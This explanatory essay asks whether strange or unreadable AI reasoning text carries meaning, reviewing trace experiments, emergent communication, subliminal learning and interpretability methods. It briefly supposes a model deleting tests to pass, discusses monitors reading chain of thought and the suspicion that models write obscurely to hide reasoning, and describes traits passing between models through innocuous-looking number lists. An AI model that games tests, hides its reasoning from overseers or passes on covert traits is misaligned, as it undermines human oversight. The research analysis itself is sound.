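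A trained model writes its own trace before it gives a path. Valmeekam and colleagues built a checker that replays this trace step by step. The checker rejects a trace for even one mistake, such as exploring a wall, jumping to a cell that isn't adjacent, never reaching the goal or leading to a different path from the one the model gives.

Correct paths often came with invalid traces. A model trained on mazes without loops wrote valid traces for 98% of the loop-free mazes it solved. The figure was 81% for a model trained on grids with randomly placed walls, and 52% in a separate experiment with mazes harder than any in the training data.

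Valmeekam and colleagues then trained new models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the trace from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes each model solved.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Mazes without loops | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | From other mazes | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
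| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on irrelevant traces never wrote a valid one, but they did at least as well as the others on all three kinds of maze, and sometimes far better. When the training data mixed the two kinds of trace, accuracy fell and then recovered as the share of irrelevant traces rose. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that models benefit from a consistent pattern in the traces, whether or not the traces are correct.

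Reinforcement learning on the final paths made the models more accurate but didn't reliably improve their traces. The model trained on correct traces for grids with random walls went from solving 56% of such grids to 89%, while the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. Trace length was also a poor guide to problem difficulty. A model trained on mazes solved only five of 100 empty grids, where the path is trivial, and it often kept writing until it ran out of space.

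These results show that a model can learn to benefit from text unrelated to its problem, but not that models trained on relevant traces ignore what they write. Extra computation isn't the only possible explanation for the benefit, because the irrelevant traces also contain general information about how grids and paths work, which may have helped in training.

The irrelevant traces still had meaning. The checker could reject them only because their format has a definite interpretation, under which they describe the wrong maze. Unlike dots, which are useful without having content, these traces have content, but it doesn't explain why they are useful.

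### School math gives a different result

A group that includes two of the same researchers later got quite different results with math problems. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial word problems, such as working out how many organs there are in a salt marsh from facts about its manatees. A program could check every step. They trained small models on problems of up to 15 steps, with various kinds of trace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. (Always answering zero would score about 15%.)

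| Training traces | Up to 15 steps | Exactly 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

Here, models did worse with irrelevant traces than with no traces. The irrelevant traces gave the models plenty of extra tokens, so the benefit of the correct traces must have come from what they contained. One possible reason for the difference is that each step of these problems needs the results of earlier steps, which a model can track in its trace.

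The shuffled traces are more like GPT-5's garbled text. A shuffled opening might begin "='s Man. 21. w 18;", which no reader could follow as a derivation, but it contains names and numbers from the problem. Models trained on such traces learned to write a scrambled opening followed by well-formed sentences. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, they did much better on 15-step problems than models without traces. But the readable sentences alone may explain the improvement. One could test this by replacing the scrambled opening with one from another problem and checking whether the answers got worse.

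Even the models trained only on correct traces sometimes got the right answer after an invalid trace. This happened in 0.5% of correct answers to 15-step problems and 32% of correct answers to 23-step problems. More than half of the invalid traces for the 23-step problems looked fine until they were compared with the problem. A plausible chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence on problems unlike those the model was trained on.

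### The case against calling these tokens thoughts

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to stop describing what models write before an answer as reasoning or thinking. They cite as evidence the maze results and similar work on question answering, in which models trained on incorrect reasoning did better than models trained on correct reasoning. They also worry about misplaced trust. In one of their studies, people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its wrong answers than people who saw only the answers. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the answer itself instead. They accept that some passages may make sense to a reader, but think this could be an accident of training on human writing.

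Kambhampati and colleagues are particularly critical of the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, for highlighting an "aha moment" in its training. They argue that nothing happens in the model comparable to the sudden insight a person may have had when saying "aha", since the model's next step differs from the last only in having one more token to read. This argument is inadequate because the model's internal state made "aha" a likely word in the first place, and that state might have changed sharply a few tokens earlier, which researchers could check.

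The maze models had never seen human language, so they may be a poor guide to models that learned from people's explanations. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results, though, when they trained an existing language model, Qwen3 8B, on the mazes. But the school math results show that relevant content sometimes matters a great deal, and Puduppully and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that chains of thought don't matter.

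Text can also be useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully record the model's reasoning. If a model writes that it will delete the tests and then deletes them, a monitor reading the text has caught something important, whether or not the sentence caused the action. Kambhampati and colleagues are right that a convincing chain of thought is a bad reason to trust an answer, but their evidence doesn't show that such text is usually meaningless.

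### Why reasoning text becomes strange

There are several explanations of how training could produce strange text, and more than one may be true of the same model:

- *Drift.* Nothing in the reward keeps the text close to English, so it wanders, without becoming any more useful.
- *Leftovers of training.* Training reinforces an odd phrase that happens to occur in successful attempts, as with ZAYA1-8B's gibberish. Similarly, a goalkeeper who saves a penalty after touching both posts may touch them every time.
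- *Compression.* The model develops a shorthand that takes fewer tokens, which is an advantage if its developers penalize long chains of thought.
- *Private use of words.* A familiar word acquires a new sense that is useful for the task, as "watchers" seems to have done for o3.
- *A fresh start.* After several failed attempts, filler puts some distance between the model and its earlier text, and makes it easier to try something new.

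The strange text contributes nothing to the answer under the first two explanations. It does something useful under the others, but only compression and private use would give it content.

Compression is the easiest of these explanations to check. When DeepSeek V3.2 works on puzzles about events named after animals, it abbreviates "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each abbreviation takes two tokens, while each full word takes only one. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full words. The model is probably imitating the way people write notes. Compression is also a poor explanation for why o3 repeats words, as in "disclaim disclaim".

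The same model can write strangely in different ways for different reasons. The long repetitions in o3's reasoning seem to come mostly from the safety training that followed its main reinforcement learning, but it had started using some words in new ways before the safety training. These odd words were more common when o3 answered science questions than in tests of whether it would scheme, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models wrote strangely to hide their reasoning, as some people suspect.

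Researchers have deliberately created private vocabularies for models. *Thinking Without Words* (2026), for example, describes a method for training a model to reason with special tokens that have no meaning in any human language. This doesn't show that ordinary training ever produces such a vocabulary by accident.

### What readable reasoning costs

If strange text is useful, making a model write normally should make its answers worse. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 tested something close to this. An earlier version, R1-Zero, had learned by reinforcement learning alone and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how they added a reward for sticking to one language:

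$$\text{language reward} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

The developers added a reward for language consistency to the reward for a correct answer. It is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so 190 words out of 200 gives 0.95. To test its effect, they trained a smaller model with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more without the reward, but stayed consistent with it, with about the same math results and slightly worse coding results.

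The small loss in coding is weak evidence that mixing languages was useful. Training for any second goal can slightly reduce performance on the first, even if the behavior it discourages has no use. Someone who knows both English and Chinese can also read a mixture of the two. The reward counts words without checking whether they make sense together, so "Ear illusions" would get the full reward.

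*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats language mixing as a possible adaptation that helps models reason. Forcing models to reason only in Latin or Chinese script considerably improved their answers to questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. So the language of the reasoning affects the answers, but unconstrained models didn't always reason in the best one.

### Gibberish from a faulty host

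Some apparent private language may not come from training. In a 2025 experiment, a researcher gave 100 hard science questions, three times each, to a copy of DeepSeek-R1 run by Targon, an outside company. GPT-4o scored how hard the reasoning was to read. The average score was 4.3, and about a fifth of the responses scored 7 or higher, many of them complete gibberish.

In 2026, another researcher ran the same code on the same questions, but with a different company, Novita, hosting the model. The average score was 2.3, no response scored above 5, and none was really illegible. The answers were also better, with the share of correct ones rising from 37% to 41% and wrong ones falling from 40% to 29%. On the questions where Targon's version had been hardest to read, it was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's.

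The exact fault is unknown, because both hosts apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision and no official version was left for comparison. But Novita's better answers strongly suggest that its copy was closer to the original. When an open model produces gibberish, it therefore makes sense to try another host before looking for a hidden language.

The researcher who ran the first experiment found the re-run convincing, but pointed out that the gibberish might still have been more useful than no reasoning. The re-run doesn't rule this out, because it compared the gibberish only with readable reasoning. In a larger set of samples from the first experiment, legibility and correctness were only very weakly correlated overall. Bad hosting also can't explain "Ear illusions", since OpenAI runs GPT-5 itself.

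### Four tests

Researchers can learn more by changing the strange text and letting the model continue from there. The table shows what to expect if the text is noise, if it only provides extra computation, or if the model uses its content.

| Change to the text | If it is noise | If it only provides extra computation | If the model uses its content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | No loss | Worse answers, but dots of the same length make up the loss | Worse answers, and dots don't fully make up the loss |
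| Shuffle its words | No loss | No loss | Worse answers if the order matters |
| Paraphrase it at the same length | No loss | No loss | No loss if the paraphrase is right, worse answers if it is wrong |
| Replace it with strange text from another problem | No loss | No loss | Worse answers, perhaps with errors that fit the other problem |

Suppose GPT-5 solves a task in 80 of 100 continuations after writing "Ear illusions". If it still solved about 80 without the phrase, the phrase would probably be noise, at least in that task. If it solved 60 without the phrase and 80 with a few dots in its place, extra computation would best explain the improvement. If it solved 60 both without the phrase and with the dots, the words themselves would seem to matter.

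Deleting text can also leave the answer unchanged because the text is redundant. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) finds that replacing the middle of a chain of thought can make the final answer easier to predict, while replacing the beginning or end makes it harder. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) describes how researchers could cut up to 30% of the tokens and keep the key steps and values. If a model writes the same result twice, deleting one copy may not change the answer, even though both copies have content.

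An edit can worsen a model's answers just because the new text is unlike anything the model would write, as the lists of animals seem to have done with Qwen3-235B. Worse answers therefore don't always show that the original text had content. Researchers should try several replacements, including strange passages that the model itself wrote elsewhere.

Unreadable text is hard to paraphrase because doing so requires a guess about what it means. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* notes that even with readable text, researchers must verify that a rewording keeps the same facts, operations and intermediate values. To test the guess that "Ear illusions" means "the test is misleading", researchers could replace it with that phrase and, separately, with several unrelated phrases. If only the first replacement worked as well as the original, that would support the guess.

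The most informative experiment is to replace the text with a passage from another problem, because words can also help as a cue, without giving any information about the task. Someone who mutters "concentrate", for example, may do better at any task. If "Ear illusions" worked like this, a copy from another problem would help just as much. But if the phrase helped when a test was misleading and did harm when the test was sound, GPT-5 would be using it as information about the test.

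## Whether people or other models can learn what an opaque output means

Deleting or replacing "Ear illusions" might show that GPT-5 uses the phrase as information, but people would still have to work out its meaning from how the model uses it. Scholars of undeciphered scripts also have to infer meaning from use, but they can't ask the writers for more examples or test their guesses on them.

### The Indus signs

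The people of the Indus civilization, in what are now Pakistan and northwest India, left thousands of inscriptions more than 4,000 years ago. Most have only a handful of signs, and no one has convincingly deciphered them. In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the signs never encoded speech and were more like the emblems of the ancient Near East.

Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2009), in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, answered with a statistical comparison. In a language, each sign usually gives some clue to the next without determining it. *Conditional entropy* measures how uncertain the next sign $Y$ remains once one knows the current sign $X$:

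$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

Conditional entropy is zero if each sign determines the next, and highest if the order is random. The Indus signs scored well below DNA and proteins, above a programming language, and closest to Sumerian. Physics Today's *Statistically speaking Indus script is a language* reported the result as showing that the script has the structure of a language.

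But many things that aren't languages also fall in the middle range. Suppose a weather forecast uses two equally common icons, sun and rain, and each day has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before. The conditional entropy is about 0.72 bits, between zero for a fixed order and one for a random order, even though the icons aren't a language.

In *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems*, Sproat tested the published measures on a larger collection of symbol systems and found none of them useful in their published form. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes two measures, one of them new, that did separate the known cases well. Both classify the Indus signs as non-linguistic. But Sproat advises caution about these measures as well, because both depend on text length and non-linguistic texts tend to be shorter.

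Rao and colleagues replied in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language* that they had never offered the similarity as proof, only as further evidence alongside the script's other language-like properties. They later complained in *On statistical measures and ancient writing systems* (2015) that Sproat had misunderstood their approach.

The modest claim is reasonable, but such evidence may be very weak. If 90% of languages and 60% of other symbol systems fell in the middle range, finding a script there would raise the probability that it was a language from 50% to only 60%. The 60% figure for other symbol systems is invented, and nobody knows the real one because it depends on which systems one counts.

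Statistics of this kind are even less helpful with language models. A program that reproduced only how often each English word follows another would write mostly nonsense, but its text would have the same conditional entropy as English. GPT-5 learned from human text, so its output could keep many of the statistical properties of language even where it no longer meant anything.

The Indus dispute is also about whether the signs are language, not whether they have content. A god's emblem represents the god, and a rain icon is wrong on a dry day. Garbled reasoning text could likewise fail every test for language and still have content, as emblems and icons do.

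### Signals that agents invented

Researchers can experiment on AI systems, which they cannot do with ancient scribes. In the late 2010s, several groups trained pairs of small neural networks to play games in which one network could help the other by sending symbols. The symbols had no meaning at the start, so any meaning they acquired had to come from the games.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt a game in which the sender sees photographs of two different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and knows which is the target. The sender sends one of 100 symbols to the receiver, which sees the same photographs in random order and has to choose the target. Both earn a reward if the receiver chooses correctly. In a harder version, the receiver sees photographs of a different beaver and a different bayonet, which should encourage the agents to use symbols for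 kinds of thing.

The agents did well without learning concepts like "beaver". Bouchacourt and Baroni compared which images each agent treated as similar. In the easier game, the sender and receiver agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but their correlation with the image-recognition network that supplied their input was only 0.33. Both agents treated a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly the same, and two similar avocados as quite different.

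Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents from the easier game still chose the target 95% of the time, and those from the harder game 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the target switched to the other image in the pair, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The agents were apparently comparing the two images on some low-level feature, as people might by saying "the brighter one".

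On a functional theory, these symbols have content because the receiver's response earns rewards by picking out the target. The content is probably a comparison that people have no word for, although it may be as simple as a difference in brightness. Translating a symbol as "beaver" because it often appears with beavers would be a mistake, which the noise test would reveal. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) similarly warns that agents can succeed by using low-level details to identify an image. According to *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024), invented signals can differ radically from human language or have no organization, so ordinary linguistic categories may not fit them.

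Messages can also look like communication when they have no effect on the agent receiving them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signaling*, where an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what their receiver does. They trained pairs of agents on games in which the rewards depended on both agents' actions. The rewards changed every round, and the agents could exchange messages before acting.

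One agent's messages indicated what it was about to do. On a measure of how much a message reveals about its sender's next action, the agents scored 0.202 in games with two actions each. But when Lowe and colleagues replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, the score for the original messages was still 0.198. The other agent never received those original messages, so their usefulness to a receiver couldn't explain why they matched the sender's actions.

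This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. Those layers separated situations by the action they called for, so the messages came to differ along with the actions. The score fell to 0.028 when each agent had a separate network for messages. In the original setup, changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent in 89% of games with two actions per agent, and in 99.9% of games with eight.

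On Skyrms's measure, these messages carry information about the sender's next action, and a human observer could use them to predict it. But they have no functional content, because nothing depends on how anyone responds to them. "Ear illusions" might be similar. If GPT-5 usually wrote the phrase just before abandoning a plan, people might learn to read it as a sign that the model was about to do so, even if the model made no use of the phrase.

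### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported the opposite case, in which outputs clearly affected the receiver but contained no message anyone could see. They instructed a *teacher* model to love an animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing any output that referred to the animal, they trained a *student*, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*.

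The effect seems to depend on the weights that the teacher and student share at the start. In the simplest case, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change $\Delta$. On the training examples, its outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

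$$s = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the training examples are about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer through numbers between unrelated models, but later experiments found some. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo. In the table, a student is a clear case if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every comparison student did. The comparison students all trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The last column shows the typical rise in that probability among clear cases, in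 percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Clear cases | Typical gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The gap is similar with larger models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Some traits don't seem to pass between model families at all. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), text from a teacher that was good at counting letters raised a student's accuracy to 59.8% in one setup, a gain of 32.5 percentage points. A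 student from a different model family scored 9.5%, no better than before, though it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a preference can pass from one model to another through numbers. Telling a teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and training a student model on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in much the same direction. Adding the shift to a model that had not been trained on the numbers made it favor the animal. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on students. The shift also changes which numbers the teacher writes, in ways specific to that model, which would explain why other models respond so much less to them.

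The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in place. With the best settings, the students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the instruction was present and 12.9% when it was absent, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia by training all the weights.

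### Whether the numbers have content

A decent argument that they do starts from the fact that the numbers carry information about the teacher. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies, ignoring order and context. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments on larger models had also found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so order must matter more in OLMo and those larger models. Either way, someone with the right statistics could presumably tell the numbers of a teacher that loves cats from those of one that loves owls.

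On this view, the weak effect on unrelated models isn't evidence that the outputs lack content, because a coded message has content even though most people can't read it. The student's weights would act as the key needed to decode the outputs.

Someone who reads "I love cats" learns something about the writer and needn't come to love cats. The student model acquires the preference itself, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it learns whose preference it was. The output therefore seems to affect the student differently from the way a text informs a reader.

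The comparison with a code also fits badly. People who can write in a code can normally read it, but Tang and colleagues found that models develop the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up at different times. At one stage of its training, a Pythia model wrote numbers that affected later versions of the model more than the version that wrote them. Blank and colleagues could also transmit random shifts in internal activity that corresponded to no trait, so the process works whether or not there is anything to communicate.

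The numbers also fail Shea and colleagues' test for functional content. The teacher continued the lists because the researchers asked it to, and the students' response did not affect which numbers it wrote. If developers repeatedly selected teachers whose numbers produced cat-loving students, the numbers might come to function as an instruction to love cats.

In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models also tended to pick up preferences similar to the teacher's, such as liking related animals. This suggests a general shift in the student's preferences more than a message about one animal. Overall, the case against the numbers having content is stronger. They are evidence about the teacher, much as handwriting is evidence about a writer, but they don't represent anything as true.

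### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that top players might lack. They kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human games.

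Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally they attempted new positions. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 or 16 positions, which would mean the grandmasters got five, three, two and one more answers right. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether they learned particular concepts, got used to the task, or picked up a general sense of which moves AlphaZero tends to choose. A comparison group could have studied the same positions with strong moves from human games.

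If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, the study is a real example of what Cappelen and Dever call integration. The grandmasters learned from examples, without definitions, and applied what they learned to new positions. AlphaZero's concepts also have a clear standard of success, since they help it choose winning moves. They are therefore much better candidates for content than the numbers that make a student model favor cats.

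However, a concept without a name may still combine familiar ideas. A grandmaster might explain a surprising move in ordinary chess terms, for example as giving up a pawn now to restrict a bishop later. The method also discarded any concept that the other network couldn't learn, so the study can't show whether AlphaZero has concepts that nobody could learn.

There is some evidence that chess models move away from human concepts in their deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65% accuracy. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift toward alien representations. It could also mean that the deeper layers are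 used to choose a move, which no longer requires those concepts.

### New words for language models

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They added each word to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's internal representation. The training examples were questions followed by a request for "a [new word] answer", each paired with a response that had some feature, such as being short or flattering.

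They then asked Gemma what the word meant. Gemma had never been given a description of the feature, but for a word that produced wrong answers, it wrote that such responses had "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Hewitt and colleagues checked these explanations with *plug-in evaluation*, in which they replaced the new word with its explanation and tested whether the model behaved the same way.

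The table shows how far each kind of request moved Gemma from its usual behavior (0%) toward the training examples (100%). A stronger model wrote the longer descriptions by summarizing Gemma's answers to a set of questions.

| Feature | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
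| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

A high score doesn't show that a description is a correct translation. The description for wrong answers included instructions to give a random word or a random string of characters. Its score of 127% means it made the answers even worse than the training examples, but a random string isn't what people mean by a wrong answer. Two instructions can have similar effects on a score without meaning the same thing, so plug-in evaluation needs to compare the answers in detail.

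Some of the synonyms look strange to people. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because the models treat it as a word for brevity and people don't.

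This is good evidence that a familiar word can have an unfamiliar use for models, as "watchers" does for o3. But the content isn't new, because people already have the word "brief". A person asked for "a lack answer" might even guess that it should lack detail. Both models also come from Google, so related training may explain the shared habit.

Some of the other synonyms probably reflect where the new word started in training more than what it came to mean. Each new word started with the internal representation of an ordinary word, usually "accurate" or "single". The word for short text started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone", which had almost no effect.

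One of the new words meant a response to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a given alternative, and people have no ordinary word for this. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% with only a few examples in its prompt. People can easily say what the word means, even though they couldn't reliably recognize these responses by reading them.

Gemma could take the new words as input but not produce them, so they aren't opaque outputs. The method could still help interpret outputs that are opaque. Researchers with access to GPT-5 could train a new word to have the same effect on the model's reasoning as "Ear illusions", ask the model to describe that word, and test the description. The model's guesses might be no better than those of human readers, but they would take little effort to collect.

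### How to decide a disputed case

The AlphaZero study gives the most support of these results to the idea that AI systems have content that people currently have no words for, although a comparison group would make it much more convincing. The image-game symbols also give some support, since the agents relied on comparisons that nobody has put into words. Subliminal learning shows only that one model's outputs can influence another model. The messages that Lowe and colleagues scrambled show even less, because they had no influence.

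Researchers who disagree about whether "Ear illusions" has content in GPT-5's reasoning could first test whether people or other models can learn to predict when GPT-5 writes it. They would collect a few hundred passages that led up to the phrase and as many from similar tasks that didn't, then remove the phrase from all of them. They would show half of the passages to people and to an unrelated model, labeled by whether the phrase came next. A comparison group would study the same passages with the labels shuffled. If the first group was better at predicting the phrase in the remaining passages, the phrase would be a sign of something that others can learn to recognize, even if they couldn't name it.

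The messages in Lowe and colleagues' games would pass this test, so the researchers would also have to change what GPT-5 reads. They could insert the phrase into new passages and check whether the model continued as if the condition people had learned to recognize from it were present. If the phrase made no difference, it would be a by-product that was useful to an observer but not to the model.

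This kind of effect could still be mere influence, like the cat-lover's numbers. To check, the researchers could add clear evidence that the condition was absent. For example, if the phrase seemed to mean that a test was misleading, they could add proof to the passage that the test was sound. A reader who took the phrase as a claim about the test would then disregard it. If GPT-5 also stopped responding to the phrase, but still responded when the proof was about a different test, it would be treating the phrase as information about the first test. If it reran the test despite the proof, the phrase would probably be only a trigger.

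If the phrase passed all three tests but the people who had learned to recognize the condition still couldn't describe it, there would be a strong case that the phrase had content that present human vocabulary can't express. If nobody could learn to recognize the condition, the result would be harder to interpret. The phrase might be noise, or the passages might leave out whatever the model was responding to, in which case researchers would have to look for it in the model's internal states.

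## What interpretability tools can show about meaning

If OpenAI's researchers recorded, as numbers, everything that happened inside GPT-5 while it wrote "Ear illusions", they still couldn't tell from the numbers alone what the phrase meant, or whether it meant anything. Interpretability tools turn such numbers into something people can understand. A good enough tool might supply the interpretation that the text lacks, but tools can also produce one that matches nothing in the model.

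### From computation to beliefs and goals

In what Chalmers calls *propositional interpretability*, researchers use computational facts about a system to work out its *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. For a neural network, these facts include its weights, inputs and outputs, history, and *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. Facts about the system's surroundings may matter too.

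Researchers can use more than behavior, which is all Davidson's interpreter has. Nearly all the computational facts about a model are available to its developers, whereas nobody could collect the physical facts about Lewis's Karl. Chalmers's version is therefore a practical research program. But it focuses more on beliefs and desires than on the meanings of words, so it could succeed completely with GPT-5 without translating "Ear illusions".

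Chalmers thinks researchers need to identify whole propositions, not just concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the model's attitude to the proposition, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Chalmers doesn't insist that these attitudes are mental states, since even a thermostat has something like a goal. He thinks researchers can study them without first deciding whether AI systems have minds.

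The long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active attitudes. Some might not be expressible in any human language, so he would invent new notation for them, though it might capture them only imperfectly. A readable chain of thought looks a little like such a log, but it is often unfaithful and leaves a lot out.

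Researchers need a theory of content to infer attitudes, such as beliefs, from activations. Chalmers finds that most such theories rely on *information* (what a state correlates with), *use* (how it affects later processing and behavior) or both. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open, so theories increasingly combine the two.

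### Probes, interventions and sparse features

Researchers train a *probe* on labeled examples to detect one piece of information in a model's activations. Chalmers describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations whether, for example, there was a black tile on the square e4. The probes did well, which shows that the activations contained this information. When researchers changed the activations to ones that corresponded to a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile, so it was also using the information. This makes it hard to deny that the network represents the board.

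However, a probe measures only what researchers trained it to measure. A probe for "the test is misleading" would return a score at "Ear illusions" even if the phrase had to do with something else, and the score wouldn't show what. Feng and colleagues have made probes more flexible. Their method finds the names and countries in a text and checks which ones the model has bound together, to infer, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. But they still had to choose those categories in advance.

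*Causal interventions* test use directly, by changing something in the model and observing the effect. Meng and colleagues located the part of a model that seemed most important when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Altering that part made the model write "Rome" instead, and advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the name of the Eiffel Tower, as someone who believed it was there probably would. Calling the result of the edit a belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome therefore partly imposes a human description on it.

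Researchers can use *sparse autoencoders* without first choosing what to look for. These tools rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. Researchers hope that each entry, or *feature*, stands for one thing. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

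The method finds the features, but people or other models have to name them, and the names can be wrong. The Golden Gate feature also responds to other bridges. A feature researchers called "sycophancy" is active when Claude is being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that one can be sycophantic without having the concept. A good control is to run the method on a network with random weights, where the features can't reflect anything the network has learned. The usual summary scores often can't distinguish trained networks from random ones.

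A list of active features also doesn't show which proposition a model is representing. If features for "test" and "misleading" were both active at "Ear illusions", GPT-5 might be representing that the test was misleading, that it wasn't, or that someone should check whether it was.

### Decoders that answer in English

Another approach is to train a language model to read activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several models to answer English questions about the original model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a row of question marks followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software takes the internal state $h$ at each question mark and adds an activation $v$ from the original model, rescaled to the same size as $h$:

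$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle learns from about a million example questions. Some are about the instructions the original model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest are about which words came just before or after the activations.

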